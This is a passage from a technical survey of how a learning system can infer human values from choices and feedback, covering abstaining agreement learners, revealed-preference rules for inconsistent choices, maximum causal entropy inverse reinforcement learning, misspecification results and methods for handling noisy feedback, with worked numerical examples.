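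An agreement learner with N hypotheses abstains at most N − 1 times, because each answer it receives eliminates at least one of them, as with Joshi and colleagues' majority vote. Suppose the traveller's weight w is a whole number of hundredths between 0.34 and 0.60. There are 27 possibilities, so the learner abstains at most 26 times, even if somebody chooses the most unhelpful cases possible. Five questions would be enough if the learner could choose them. If w can be any real number in that range, there is no limit on abstentions, because each unhelpful case might rule out only a tiny part of the range.

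Richer answers help here too. Suppose the person reports an exact score for each option, and the score is a weighted sum of d attributes with unknown weights. The learner can then work out the score of any option that is a linear combination of options it has already seen. It abstains only when an option is not such a combination, which can happen at most d times.

### Moral concepts, and what happens when the right one is missing

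The forum essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* asks whether guarantees like these could help a system learn moral concepts. Ordinary statistical guarantees apply only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Bounds on the total number of mistakes don't require this, but they don't specify when the mistakes will happen, and one might happen in a pivotal decision. The essay therefore favours active learning, in which the system finds cases where its hypotheses disagree and asks about them. In principle, the system could then learn the right concept without making a mistake.

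The essay's main concern is that there may be no question that splits the class well. Suppose one hypothesis is that breaking a promise is always wrong, and each of a million others makes an exception for one situation. If the first is true, each question eliminates at most one of the others. Hanneke and colleagues' pessimistic learner failed in a similar way on a class with a single exceptional prompt. The essay predicts this problem whenever the hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs. It suggests that the learner might favour the first hypothesis for its short description, but leaves open whether that would work. Favouring a hypothesis would also give up the agreement rule's guarantee.

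In the comments on the essay, a reader and the author agreed that the method depends heavily on the choice of hypothesis class. The author added that it works very badly if the class doesn't contain the right hypothesis. If the class does contain it, the system either finds that hypothesis or reports that it is uncertain.

For example, suppose the class contains only two hypotheses, that breaking a promise is always wrong and that it is wrong except to prevent an injury. The person in fact also thinks it is fine to break a promise made under threat. The learner asks about a promise broken to prevent an injury, is told this was fine, and drops the first hypothesis. With only one hypothesis left, the learner no longer abstains, and it will answer that breaking a promise made to a kidnapper is wrong. A correction would rule out the last hypothesis and expose the problem, but without any disagreement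 the learner has no reason to ask for one.

Another difficulty, according to the essay, is that a system could learn to judge written descriptions of moral decisions but be unable to apply that judgement, because its own model of the world may not translate into descriptions that people understand.

### When a person's choices conflict

All of this assumes that some hypothesis fits every choice. If someone chooses pie over soup one evening but strictly prefers soup to pie at lunch the next day, no single ranking of dishes fits both occasions. Some economists measure how inconsistent such a record is, and others study what we can still conclude from it.

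In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances, such as the time of day or the order of the menu. If our diner never takes salad when soup or pie is on offer, both are better than salad, but the rule doesn't rank soup against pie. One could argue that the evening choice is wiser because the diner is not yet hungry, or that the lunchtime choice is better informed. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone can't settle which argument is right.

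The rule never produces a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every finite set. Suppose a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. Offered all three, the person must choose one. But each is worse than one of the others, so by the rule the person would not choose any of them, which is a contradiction. The rule can still leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the person picks a over b, b over c, c over a, and a from all three. Then a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

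Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can make more comparisons without sometimes ranking an available option above one the person chose. In some cases their rule is equivalent to the agreement rule. Suppose a person would pay at most £10 for a box of chocolates after hearing a low number and at most £16 after hearing a high one, but chooses consistently as long as the number stays the same. If each number can occur with every set of options, their rule ranks x above y exactly when x has the higher utility under every number. It ranks the box above £8 and below £20, but doesn't rank it against £12.

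Unlike in the earlier results, new evidence can take conclusions away. "x is better than y" requires that the person never choose y over x in any situation, so a single new choice of y over x cancels it. A learner with a short record therefore has to treat its conclusions as provisional or rely on a theory of what the person would do in situations it hasn't seen.

### Options that nobody noticed

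People also fail to choose things because they overlook them. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) give the example of somebody who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best option there, even though something better may be on the second page.

Suppose a person picks the best of the options they notice, and removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what they notice. If they choose x, but removing y from the list changes their choice, they must have noticed y, since otherwise its removal would have made no difference. So they saw both and preferred x.

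Masatlioglu and colleagues report that this method can reach the opposite conclusion from Bernheim and Rangel's rule. A traveller booking a hotel could produce such a case:

| Hotels on the list | Choice |
|---|---|
| Beach, Garden, Airport | Beach |
| Beach, Airport | Airport |
| Station, Garden, Airport | Garden |
| Garden, Airport | Airport |
| Any list with both Beach and Station | Garden if it is there, otherwise Station |

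Removing Garden from the first list changes the choice from Beach to Airport, so the traveller prefers Beach to Garden. Removing Station from the third list changes the choice from Garden to Airport, so the traveller prefers Garden to Station. The traveller therefore prefers Beach to Station. But Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks Station above Beach, because the traveller never books Beach when Station is on the list. In the attention model, the traveller prefers Beach but overlooks it whenever Station is on the list.

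### Comparing two options through a third

*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) starts from choices between pairs of options that don't all fit one ranking. It counts x as at least as good as y if x does at least as well as y in comparisons with every other option. More exactly, for every option z, if the person finds z at least as good as x, they must also find z at least as good as y, and if they find y at least as good as z, they must also find x at least as good as z.

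Suppose someone likes sweet tea but can't taste a difference of one spoonful of sugar. They prefer two spoonfuls to no sugar, but are indifferent between no sugar and one spoonful, and between one spoonful and two. These judgments are inconsistent, because the two indifferences together imply indifference between no sugar and two spoonfuls. The transitive core is a rule that resolves the inconsistency by comparing how each option fares against the others. One spoonful ties with two, while no sugar loses to two, so the rule ranks one spoonful above no sugar. By the same reasoning, it ranks two spoonfuls above one. If the person instead preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, the rule would leave all three unranked.

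Nishimura shows that this is the only rule with six properties he considers reasonable. For instance, it may rank x at or above y only if the person's direct choices do too, and it must accept any choice that isn't part of a cycle. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) takes a related approach to risky options. It keeps the largest transitive part of a person's choices that fits with the rest and satisfies the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse their order.

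### Too weak, or too dependent on hidden assumptions?

One criticism of rules like these is that they may conclude too little. Nishimura considers a rule that never compares any two different options and writes that, although it makes no incorrect inference, "it is likely useless". Bernheim and Rangel's rule can end up comparing almost no options if a person's choices often conflict. They describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule can't rank taking strawberry jam against taking nothing, even though the shopper may simply have felt overwhelmed by the thirty jars.

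Bernheim and Rangel reply that, according to useful theories of behaviour, people's choices have a good deal of order, and that where choices conflict we should accept the ambiguity. An analyst may also exclude choices a person made while confused or manipulated, if the analyst gives reasons. Excluding choices never removes a conclusion and may add some.

The opposite complaint is that the rule contains a choice model after all. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that it makes sense only if people consider every option. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for starting from an explicit model of how people choose, though they acknowledge that this has its own problems. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, however, defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach because it doesn't need possibly unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

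The two sides partly mean different things by "better". Bernheim and Rangel use it to describe a pattern in what a person chooses, which guides a planner who wants to defer to those choices. A value learner wants to know what the person cares about, and for that purpose the critics are right, because the hotel example shows that the rule can get a preference backwards. But the attention model also has to assume some restriction on what people notice. Otherwise any choices would fit any preference, since a person may have overlooked everything except the option they took. A cautious learner could keep both models in its class and assert only what they agree on, but it would then draw no conclusion about whether the person prefers Beach or Station.

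### Outcomes that nobody has tested

Even if people's choices are perfectly consistent, a learner sees them choose among only a small share of the things they care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had occasion to show this preference, but we can predict that a stranger has it. According to de Font-Reaulx, this is possible because many values serve other values. A scorpion threatens health and safety, which we already have reason to think the stranger wants.

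He proposes that a learner should represent these connections. An outcome's value is then its worth in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other outcomes they value. For example, suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −100 points and thinks a vaccination would lower her risk from 20% to 8%. She expects to lose 20 points without the vaccination and 8 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 12 points to her even if she gets nothing from it directly. A learner that saw only the vaccination and treated it as rewarding in itself would mistake a means for an end, much like the learners Marklund and colleagues studied. It also couldn't infer that Miriam wants to avoid the flu.

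De Font-Reaulx has in mind a learner that assigns probabilities to hypotheses, but the same structure would help an agreement learner. If every hypothesis gives the flu a negative value, and Miriam believes that the vaccine lowers her risk, then all the hypotheses agree that she would want the vaccine, however much they disagree about how bad the flu is. This holds only if the class also excludes hypotheses in which she strongly dislikes the injection itself. Otherwise, the learner has to abstain.

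He argues that this structure would make it easy to infer how people feel about catastrophes that have never happened, because these would damage nearly everything people value. That is plausible for catastrophes and scorpions, but the structure helps less with, for example, a new technology that would make people richer but lonelier. How people would feel about that depends on how much each effect matters, and hypotheses that fit the same past choices may differ on this.

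The inference also depends on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx mentions someone who values smoking only because they think it has negligible effects on their health. He leaves open whether an assistant should help this person smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts.

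## Is the maximum-entropy explanation the least committal one?

A learner that follows the agreement rule may have to abstain on many of the questions a system needs answered, but the maximum-entropy rule always produces an answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 for cases where the data fit many probability distributions. He argued that choosing any distribution except the one with the highest entropy would assume information that nobody has. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a version of the rule as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

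### Where the exponential form comes from

Suppose a driver can take three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 tolls, and we know only that the driver paid 0.5 tolls per trip on average. If the driver took the third route on a share t of trips, the first route's share must be 0.5 + t and the second's must be 0.5 − 2t. Any t from 0 to 0.25 fits this average.

The rule chooses the probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ that maximise the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, provided that they add up to 1 and give an average of 0.5 tolls. The standard way to handle such conditions is to multiply each by an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the quantity to be maximised:

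L = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + θ(Σ k pₖ − 0.5) + μ(Σ pₖ − 1).

At the maximum, a small change in any pₖ leaves L unchanged, so

−log pₖ − 1 + θk + μ = 0, and therefore pₖ = exp(θk)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every extra toll thus multiplies the probability by the same factor, x = exp(θ). The average is 0.5 when 3x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.434. The three probabilities are then about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

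The multiplier θ is the logarithm of 0.434, or about −0.83. Inverse reinforcement learning treats it as the reward for paying a toll, so a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. If there are several features, such as tolls, minutes and turns, each has its own multiplier, and the reward is the sum of the features weighted by their multipliers. But the calculation introduced θ only to get the average right. Gleave and Toyer call interpreting it as a reward "(somewhat) justified", because the resulting equations resemble those for an agent that maximises reward.

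A program can find θ by repeated adjustment. With θ = 0, all routes are equally likely and the average is 1 toll, which is too high by 0.5, so the program lowers θ to −0.5. The average falls to 0.68, still too high by 0.18, so the next θ is −0.68. With more steps, θ approaches −0.83. Gleave and Toyer show that these steps also maximise the probability of the observed behaviour under the exponential choice model, if the reward is linear in the features. Developers often replace the linear reward with a neural network. The entropy argument no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

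### Why the entropy has to be causal

When people make a series of choices, the features are totals over the trajectory, such as the total tolls paid on a journey. If the result of every action is certain, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ziebart and colleagues introduced this method in 2008.

The method goes wrong when results depend on chance. Suppose a commuter can take a train that is always punctual or a bus that is late half the time, and we have no evidence about which they prefer. There are three possible trajectories: train, punctual bus and late bus. The entropy over trajectories is highest when all three are equally likely, so the method predicts that the commuter takes the bus two-thirds of the time. The bus gets a higher probability than the train only because it is unpredictable.

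In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced the ordinary entropy with *causal entropy*, which adds up the entropy of each action given the state in which the person chooses it:

H = Σ γᵗ H(Aₜ | Sₜ).

Causal entropy leaves out the randomness of the world. The commuter's causal entropy is highest when they are equally likely to take the train or the bus. If every action has a certain result, causal entropy equals the entropy that includes the world's randomness.

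Maximising causal entropy while matching the features gives the policy

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions. V is a "soft" maximum, which exceeds the value of the best action when there are alternatives. Two actions worth 3 points each give V = 3 + log 2, or about 3.69. A program computes V for the last step first and works backwards. This is the choice model under which, as Skalse and colleagues proved, unlimited data determine the reward up to shaping.

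Gleave and Toyer warn that people look reckless under a seemingly simpler method, which keeps the 2008 formula and multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of the chance events in it. Suppose a driver can take a safe road worth 1 point or a mountain road worth 3 points half the time and −100 otherwise. The weights are e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the safe road, e³/2 ≈ 10 for a lucky mountain trip and almost nothing for an unlucky one. The formula therefore gives lucky mountain trips a probability of 79%, which no driver could achieve, since half of all mountain trips go badly. A learner using it would wrongly conclude that a driver who sensibly avoids the mountain gains little from a lucky trip. The causal model instead uses the mountain road's average value, −48.5, so the driver almost never takes it.

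### What matching the features guarantees

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 why matching average features is useful. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected reward is the same weighted sum of their averages. An imitator who matches the person's averages therefore earns the same expected reward, even if nobody knows the weights. For example, if each toll lowers the reward by c points, and the driver and the imitator both average 0.5 tolls per trip, both lose an average of 0.5c points per trip.

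The guarantee holds for every t from 0 to 0.25, so it doesn't depend on entropy, but it does depend on the features. Suppose the driver splits trips evenly between the first two routes because a route with one toll loses 1 point, while the third route, with two tolls and a frightening tunnel, loses 10. The driver then loses an average of 0.5 points per trip. The maximum-entropy imitator takes the third route 12% of the time and loses 0.27 + 1.16 = 1.43 points, nearly three times as much. The guarantee also doesn't ensure any improvement on the person, so if the driver often chose badly, the imitator does equally badly.

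### What the highest entropy guarantees

A second guarantee concerns prediction. The *logarithmic loss* of a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In bits, the loss is 1 if that probability was 1/2 and 2 if it was 1/4. If the true distribution could be any that matches the observed averages, the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss of any forecast.

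The toll example shows why. The forecast's losses on the three routes are about 0.70, 1.90 and 3.11 bits. They rise by equal steps because the probabilities fall by equal factors, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of tolls. It is 1.30 bits if the driver splits trips evenly between the first two routes, and also if the driver takes the free route on 75% of trips and the third route on the rest. Any other forecast would have an expected loss above 1.30 bits if the driver's true probabilities were 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

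This protection can mean a larger loss than a riskier forecast would have. A forecast of an even split between the first two routes would lose only 1 bit per trip if it were right, but its loss would be infinite if the driver ever took the third. The guarantee also fails if the average is wrong. If the driver's average rises to 1 toll, the expected loss of the maximum-entropy forecast increases to 1.90 bits.

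Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat the forecast as a game in which a decision maker minimises the loss and nature maximises it. They show that maximising entropy and minimising the worst expected loss are dual problems, and extend this result to arbitrary decision problems and losses. Each loss has its own entropy, so there is no special reason to treat the entropy for logarithmic loss as neutral unless that is the loss that matters.

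*Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) uses another pair, the Brier score and a form of Tsallis entropy. The paper's Brier score is half the sum of the squared differences between each option's forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the option happened and 0 otherwise. The matching entropy is half the average of 1 − π(a|s). In the toll example, maximizing this entropy gives the third route 8% instead of 12%. If the average were 0.3 tolls, the third route would get no probability at all, while the usual rule would still give it about 5%.

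This matters most when there are many bad options. Suppose one action is 5 points better than each of 1,000 others. The exponential rule gives each bad action only e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7% of the weight of the good one, but together they outweigh it, so the good action gets a probability of 13%. With Tsallis entropy at the same weight, it gets 100%. In simulated robot control tasks, Lee and colleagues' method earned higher average rewards than the earlier imitation methods they compared it with. But a learner that rules actions out entirely can be badly wrong if the person sometimes takes them.

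### Least committal about what?

Researchers still present the rule as the neutral choice. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, call the policy it selects "the least biased explanation of the data". They extend the rule to mean-field games, which model large populations where each member responds to the population's overall behaviour. Besides matching long-run average features, the inferred policy must keep the population's distribution over states constant when everybody follows it. Their model has no discounting, so repeated calculation of V may not converge, but they prove that a modified calculation does. In two numerical examples, on malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched those of the experts. The method assumes that the features are given and that their true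 averages are known.

But the result depends on the choice of features. Suppose again that the driver splits trips evenly between the first two routes. A designer who matches the average number of tolls gets 12% for the third route. One who matches only the share of trips with any toll gets 25%, because the rule then divides the toll trips equally between the second and third routes. Matching the share of trips on each route would give 0%. The average doesn't show that the driver never took the third route. After 100 trips without that route, a forecast of 12% is hard to defend, because if it were right, the chance of such a record would be about 4 in a million.

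The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the free route has two lanes, and the designer enters each lane as a separate route. With four options, the maximum-entropy distribution gives the original third route a probability of 14%, and the estimated cost of a toll falls from 0.83 points to 0.41. The driver's behavior is the same, but with two free options on the list, a weaker aversion to tolls is enough to explain the free trips.

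*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) gives a similar example of three equally good paths, two of which share most of their length. The usual rule gives each path a probability of 1/3. But if the two overlapping paths differ only over very short stretches, a traveller would hardly see them as separate, and we should expect probabilities close to 1/2 for the distinct path and 1/4 for each of the other two. The usual rule misses this because it has a property econometricians call *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds between two paths depend only on the rewards of those two, regardless of what other paths are available.

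Mai and colleagues weight entropy more heavily in some states than in others. If the choice at the small fork gets almost no weight, the traveller first chooses between two nearly equal options and then splits the second option's probability between its two branches, which gives the probabilities one would expect. The method estimates the weights along with the reward, using features such as how much the paths overlap. On real taxi trips and in a grid world, it recovered rewards and trajectories better than the usual versions did. It also keeps a worst-case guarantee, but for a loss weighted in the same way, so the method requires a commitment to those weights.

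All the distributions in this table come from a maximum-entropy rule applied to the same even split between the first two routes. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| What the rule matches | No toll | One toll | Two tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of trips with any toll | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Average number of tolls | 62% | 27% | 12% |
| Average tolls, with the free route listed twice | 64% | 21% | 14% |
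| Average tolls, with Tsallis entropy | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Share of trips on each route | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An agreement learner that knew only the average number of tolls would conclude only that the driver takes the third route on at most 25% of trips. That is a weaker claim than specifying any single distribution. The maximum-entropy rule instead chooses one distribution to represent a whole class, as Grünwald and Dawid (2002) describe it in *Game theory, maximum generalized entropy, minimum discrepancy, robust Bayes and Pythagoras*. They note that the reasons for choosing it this way have often been controversial. The worst-case guarantee is a good reason to use the maximum-entropy distribution when a system must bet on one forecast and the loss is logarithmic, but a system that can work with a range of probabilities doesn't need to pick a single distribution.

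### One pattern of human error

As a theory of what people value, the rule makes a stronger commitment. The exponential form allows for mistakes, because it gives every action some probability. Gleave and Toyer count this as an advantage, since otherwise a single mistake might rule out every interesting reward. But the form also specifies how often people make each mistake. If people make mistakes in a different pattern, the learner may infer the wrong reward, however much data it has.

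Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which departures from the maximum-entropy model are harmless. In the model, a person maximises total reward plus α times the causal entropy, so a larger α means more random behaviour. Their theorem covers a learner that assumes one value of α and finds a reward that reproduces the observed policy exactly. A departure is harmless if the learned reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, in the environment where the learner observed the person. The only departure that is harmless for every possible true reward is a value of α different from the one the learner assumed.

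This is because two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by shaping, by a positive rescaling, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Of these, only rescaling affects what the person does under this model, and it has the same effect as changing α. For example, if the learner assumes that α is 1 when it is really 2, it will infer a penalty of 0.83 points for a toll instead of 1.67. It will still infer that tolls are bad and rank every plan correctly.

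A seemingly small change in the pattern of error can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose a diner chooses between a restaurant with one dish, worth 0.7 points, and another with two dishes, worth 1 point each. The diner is Boltzmann-rational, with odds that depend on the best dish at each restaurant, and chooses the second 57% of the time. A learner that assumes the maximum causal entropy model adds log 2 to the value of a restaurant with two equally good dishes. If all three dishes were equally good, it would predict that the diner chooses the second restaurant 67% of the time. Because the diner does so only 57% of the time, the learner infers that the first restaurant's dish is better by about 0.39 points, when it is actually worse by 0.3.

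Under the theorem's standard, a model fails if some possible reward leads to a wrong ranking of any pair of policies, even if the pair is unimportant and the reward unlikely. A weaker standard requires only that the learned reward have the same best policies as the true one. Under that standard, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality works for any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The maximum causal entropy model also tolerates more kinds of misspecification than it does under the stricter standard, but Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe them. They rank its robustness between that of Boltzmann rationality and that of perfect optimality, which tolerates no misspecification.

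None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard. Small errors of this kind can do more harm than Skalse and Abate assumed in 2023. Their 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measures the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring differences in scale and shaping. It shows that however small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the true and the learned reward can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large. Shaping terms that cancel at a discount factor of 0.9 leave a remainder at 0.89, and since those terms can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward. A good deal of research suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor.

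Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight change in the person's observed policy can produce a learned reward almost as far from the true one as the scale allows. The proof uses rewards very close to zero, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Someone who takes one of two routes 51% of the time has hardly any preference, and a slight change that lowers the figure to 49% reverses the preference the learner infers. On a scale that ignores the size of rewards, this counts as a complete error, although the person would barely notice the difference. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such tiny rewards from the hypothesis class. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong choice model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

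## What happens when the feedback contains mistakes?

Under the agreement rule, the learner discards a value hypothesis as soon as one answer contradicts it. People misread timetables, press the wrong button and choose in a hurry, so the learner will eventually discard the true hypothesis. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being mistaken, the probability of at least one mistake in 20 answers is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

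Suppose the traveller from the journey example now chooses (3, 0) over (0, 7). These score 3w and 7 − 7w, so w must be at least 0.7. But the earlier choice of (1, 4) over (3, 1) required w to be at most 0.6, so no weight fits all three choices. The traveller may have come to care more about speed since then. If not, and if the scoring formula is right, at least one choice was a mistake.

A learner can restore consistency by dropping either of the two conflicting choices. Dropping (3, 0) over (0, 7) leaves the weights from 1/3 to 3/5, as before. Dropping (1, 4) over (3, 1) leaves the weights from 0.7 to 1. The two repairs rank the journeys (2, 1) and (1, 3) in opposite orders. These journeys score 1 + w and 3 − 2w, so (2, 1) is better only if w is above 2/3. A cautious learner accepts only what holds under both repairs, which is that w is at least 1/3. It does not rank (2, 1) against (1, 3),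 but it still concludes that (5, 1) is better than (1, 2), since that requires only a weight above 1/5.

When the learner had seen only two choices and allowed for one mistake, it couldn't even conclude that w is at least 1/3. The new choice makes that conclusion possible, although it contradicts an earlier choice. Choosing (4, 1) over (2, 2) and choosing (3, 0) over (0, 7) each imply that w is at least 1/3, and a traveller who made only one mistake got at least one of these two choices right.

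More generally, a learner can keep every hypothesis that contradicts at most k answers. The true hypothesis stays in this set if the person makes at most k mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, allowing for 4 mistakes in 20 answers is enough 96% of the time.

### One wrong approval

Under the smallest-set rule, a mistake can be consistent with all the other feedback. The person in the heating example accepts 17 to 23 degrees and has approved 19, 20.5 and 22. Suppose they approve 28 by accident. The smallest range that covers all four approvals is 19 to 28, so the learner approves temperatures up to 5 degrees too high. If the person only gives examples of what they accept, the error is permanent, because approvals can never shrink the range. An assistant that looks for the cheapest temperature on a hot day will then choose 28. A rejection at 25 would expose the mistake, since no range contains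 22 and 28 but not 25.

Collecting more approvals makes such an error more likely. If 1% of approvals are mistaken, the 199 approvals that would bring wrongful refusals down to 1% have an 86% chance of including at least one mistake.

If we know that at most one approval is wrong, we can make the learner approve only what it would still approve no matter which single example we removed. In the heating example, that is the range from the second-lowest approved temperature to the second-highest, or 20.5 to 22. This range is safe again, but the learner refuses about twice as many acceptable temperatures as before.

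### Dropping as few choices as possible

Economists face the same problem with purchases. On Monday, the shopper from the earlier example bought 6 units of fruit and 4 of bread, written (6, 4). The shopper bought (3, 6) on Tuesday and, after prices changed again, (2, 7) on Wednesday. The table shows what each bundle would have cost on each day.

| Day (price of fruit, price of bread) | (6, 4) | (3, 6) | (2, 7) |
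|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (£1, £1) | £10, bought | £9 | £9 |
| Tuesday (£2, £1) | £16 | £12, bought | £11 |
| Wednesday (£1, £2) | £14 | £15 | £16, bought |

On Monday the shopper bought (6, 4) when (2, 7) was cheaper, but on Wednesday the shopper bought (2, 7) when (6, 4) was cheaper, so the two purchases conflict. Wednesday's purchase conflicts with Tuesday's in the same way. Removing Wednesday's purchase makes the record consistent, while removing only Monday's or only Tuesday's leaves a conflict.

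*Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985) presents a program that finds every smallest set of purchases whose removal leaves a consistent record. It represents each purchase as a point and draws an arrow from one purchase to another if the shopper could have afforded the second bundle when buying the first. A loop of arrows is a contradiction. The program picks a purchase and tries both removing and keeping it. To keep a purchase, it connects every point that leads to it directly with every point it leads to, so that loops through that purchase can still be detected. A purchase with an arrow to itself must be removed. The program abandons a branch of the search once that branch can no longer match the best solution so far.

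A cautious learner needs to find all the smallest repairs, because in the journey example a program that stopped at the first one would confidently give one of two opposite answers. The search can be slow. Heufer and Hjertstrand write in *Consistent Subsets* that the original algorithm isn't feasible for larger data sets, and they offer two faster methods for finding a largest consistent subset. Dean and Martin turn the task into a covering problem, which is hard in the worst case but has good algorithms. This let them solve, in under a second, some cases that previously couldn't be solved.

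### Many small mistakes

Afriat's efficiency index allows for small errors in every purchase instead of large errors in a few. It assumes only that the shopper prefers each purchase to bundles that cost less than some share e of the money spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.9 for this shopper. Just below that value, Monday's purchase of (6, 4) no longer shows that the shopper prefers it to (2, 7), which would have cost only 10% less.

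Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that if a shopper has an index of 0.9, some utility function fits on which they could never have saved much more than 10% of what they spent and been equally satisfied. A program can find the index by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and testing for contradictions, so ten tests locate it to within 0.001.

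The two repairs can give conflicting answers about what the shopper wants. Dropping Wednesday's purchase leaves Monday's, which implies that (6, 4) is better than (2, 7). Afriat's index keeps Wednesday's comparison, because (6, 4) would have saved the shopper 12.5% that day, and drops Monday's, so it implies that (2, 7) is better. Removing purchases makes sense if the shopper makes a few mistakes of any size, and Afriat's index makes sense if every purchase may be slightly off. A learner that doesn't know which kind of mistakes the shopper makes should abstain from ranking this pair.

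Afriat's index also applies to fewer kinds of choice than Houtman and Maks's count of contradictory choices. Afriat's method shrinks every budget towards a fixed origin and assumes that more is better, while the count does neither. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) therefore uses the count for data on people with an ideal point.

An error rate measured in one setting, such as a short test, may be wrong in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 people with 22 investment decisions the same people made in an experiment. People's consistency in the supermarket was uncorrelated with their consistency in the experiment on all four indices, including the two above. Among another 302 people, consistency was moderately correlated across three experimental tasks. Choices in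 the supermarket were more random, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts.

### Keeping every hypothesis that is likely enough

A learner with a model of how often people err can compare hypotheses by their *likelihood*, the probability they give to the observed answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

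An option with a 1-point advantage is chosen 73% of the time, and one with a 3-point advantage 95% of the time. If the traveller's weight is 0.5, the three observed choices have probabilities of 0.62, 0.62 and 0.12, and their product gives a likelihood of about 0.046. The likelihood is highest, at 0.158, when the weight is about 0.79.

A *likelihood set* contains every hypothesis whose likelihood is close enough to the best. If the learner keeps every weight at least a tenth as likely as the best one, 0.79, the set runs from about 0.38 to 1. The set of strictly consistent weights is empty, so the learner can apply the agreement rule to the likelihood set instead. It again ranks (5, 1) above (1, 2) and abstains on (2, 1) and (1, 3).

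The two repairs of the journey data are equally good if we only count contradictions, but the Bradley-Terry model favours high weights because it makes small mistakes more probable than large ones. At a weight of 0.5, choosing (3, 0) was a mistake of 2 points. At 0.79, choosing (1, 4) was a mistake of slightly less than 1 point. If people made mistakes less than half the time, and equally often however much the options differed in value, the most likely weights would be exactly those that contradict the fewest choices.

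Likelihood sets shrink as comparisons accumulate, though much more slowly than consistent sets do. Suppose the true weight is near 7/15 and the learner asks n times about (9, 1) and (1, 8), whose scores differ by 15w − 7. At a distance d from the best weight, the log-likelihood is lower by about n × (15²/8) × d². Setting this equal to log 10 gives d ≈ 0.29/√n, so the set extends about 0.03 in each direction after 100 answers, and halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the weight to an interval 0.008 wide took five well-chosen questions when the traveller made no errors, but takes about 4,700 answers with these errors. With many answers, the set contains the true weight about 97% of the time, provided the model is right and the errors are independent.

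When there are many options, accuracy also depends on which ones people compare. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair using its *effective resistance*, which treats every comparison as an electrical resistor between two options. If ten dishes are lined up and people compare each neighboring pair 100 times, the resistance between the first and last dish is nine times what 100 direct comparisons would give, so the typical error is about three times as large. Their bound also includes a term that depends on how well connected the whole network of comparisons is. If no chain of comparisons links the soups to the desserts, more data about each group can't rank one group against the other.

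A learner can still learn from feedback with quite frequent errors if they are the kind its model assumes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. As the number of comparisons grew, the results followed the same general trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend only after more comparisons.

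### What mistakes reveal

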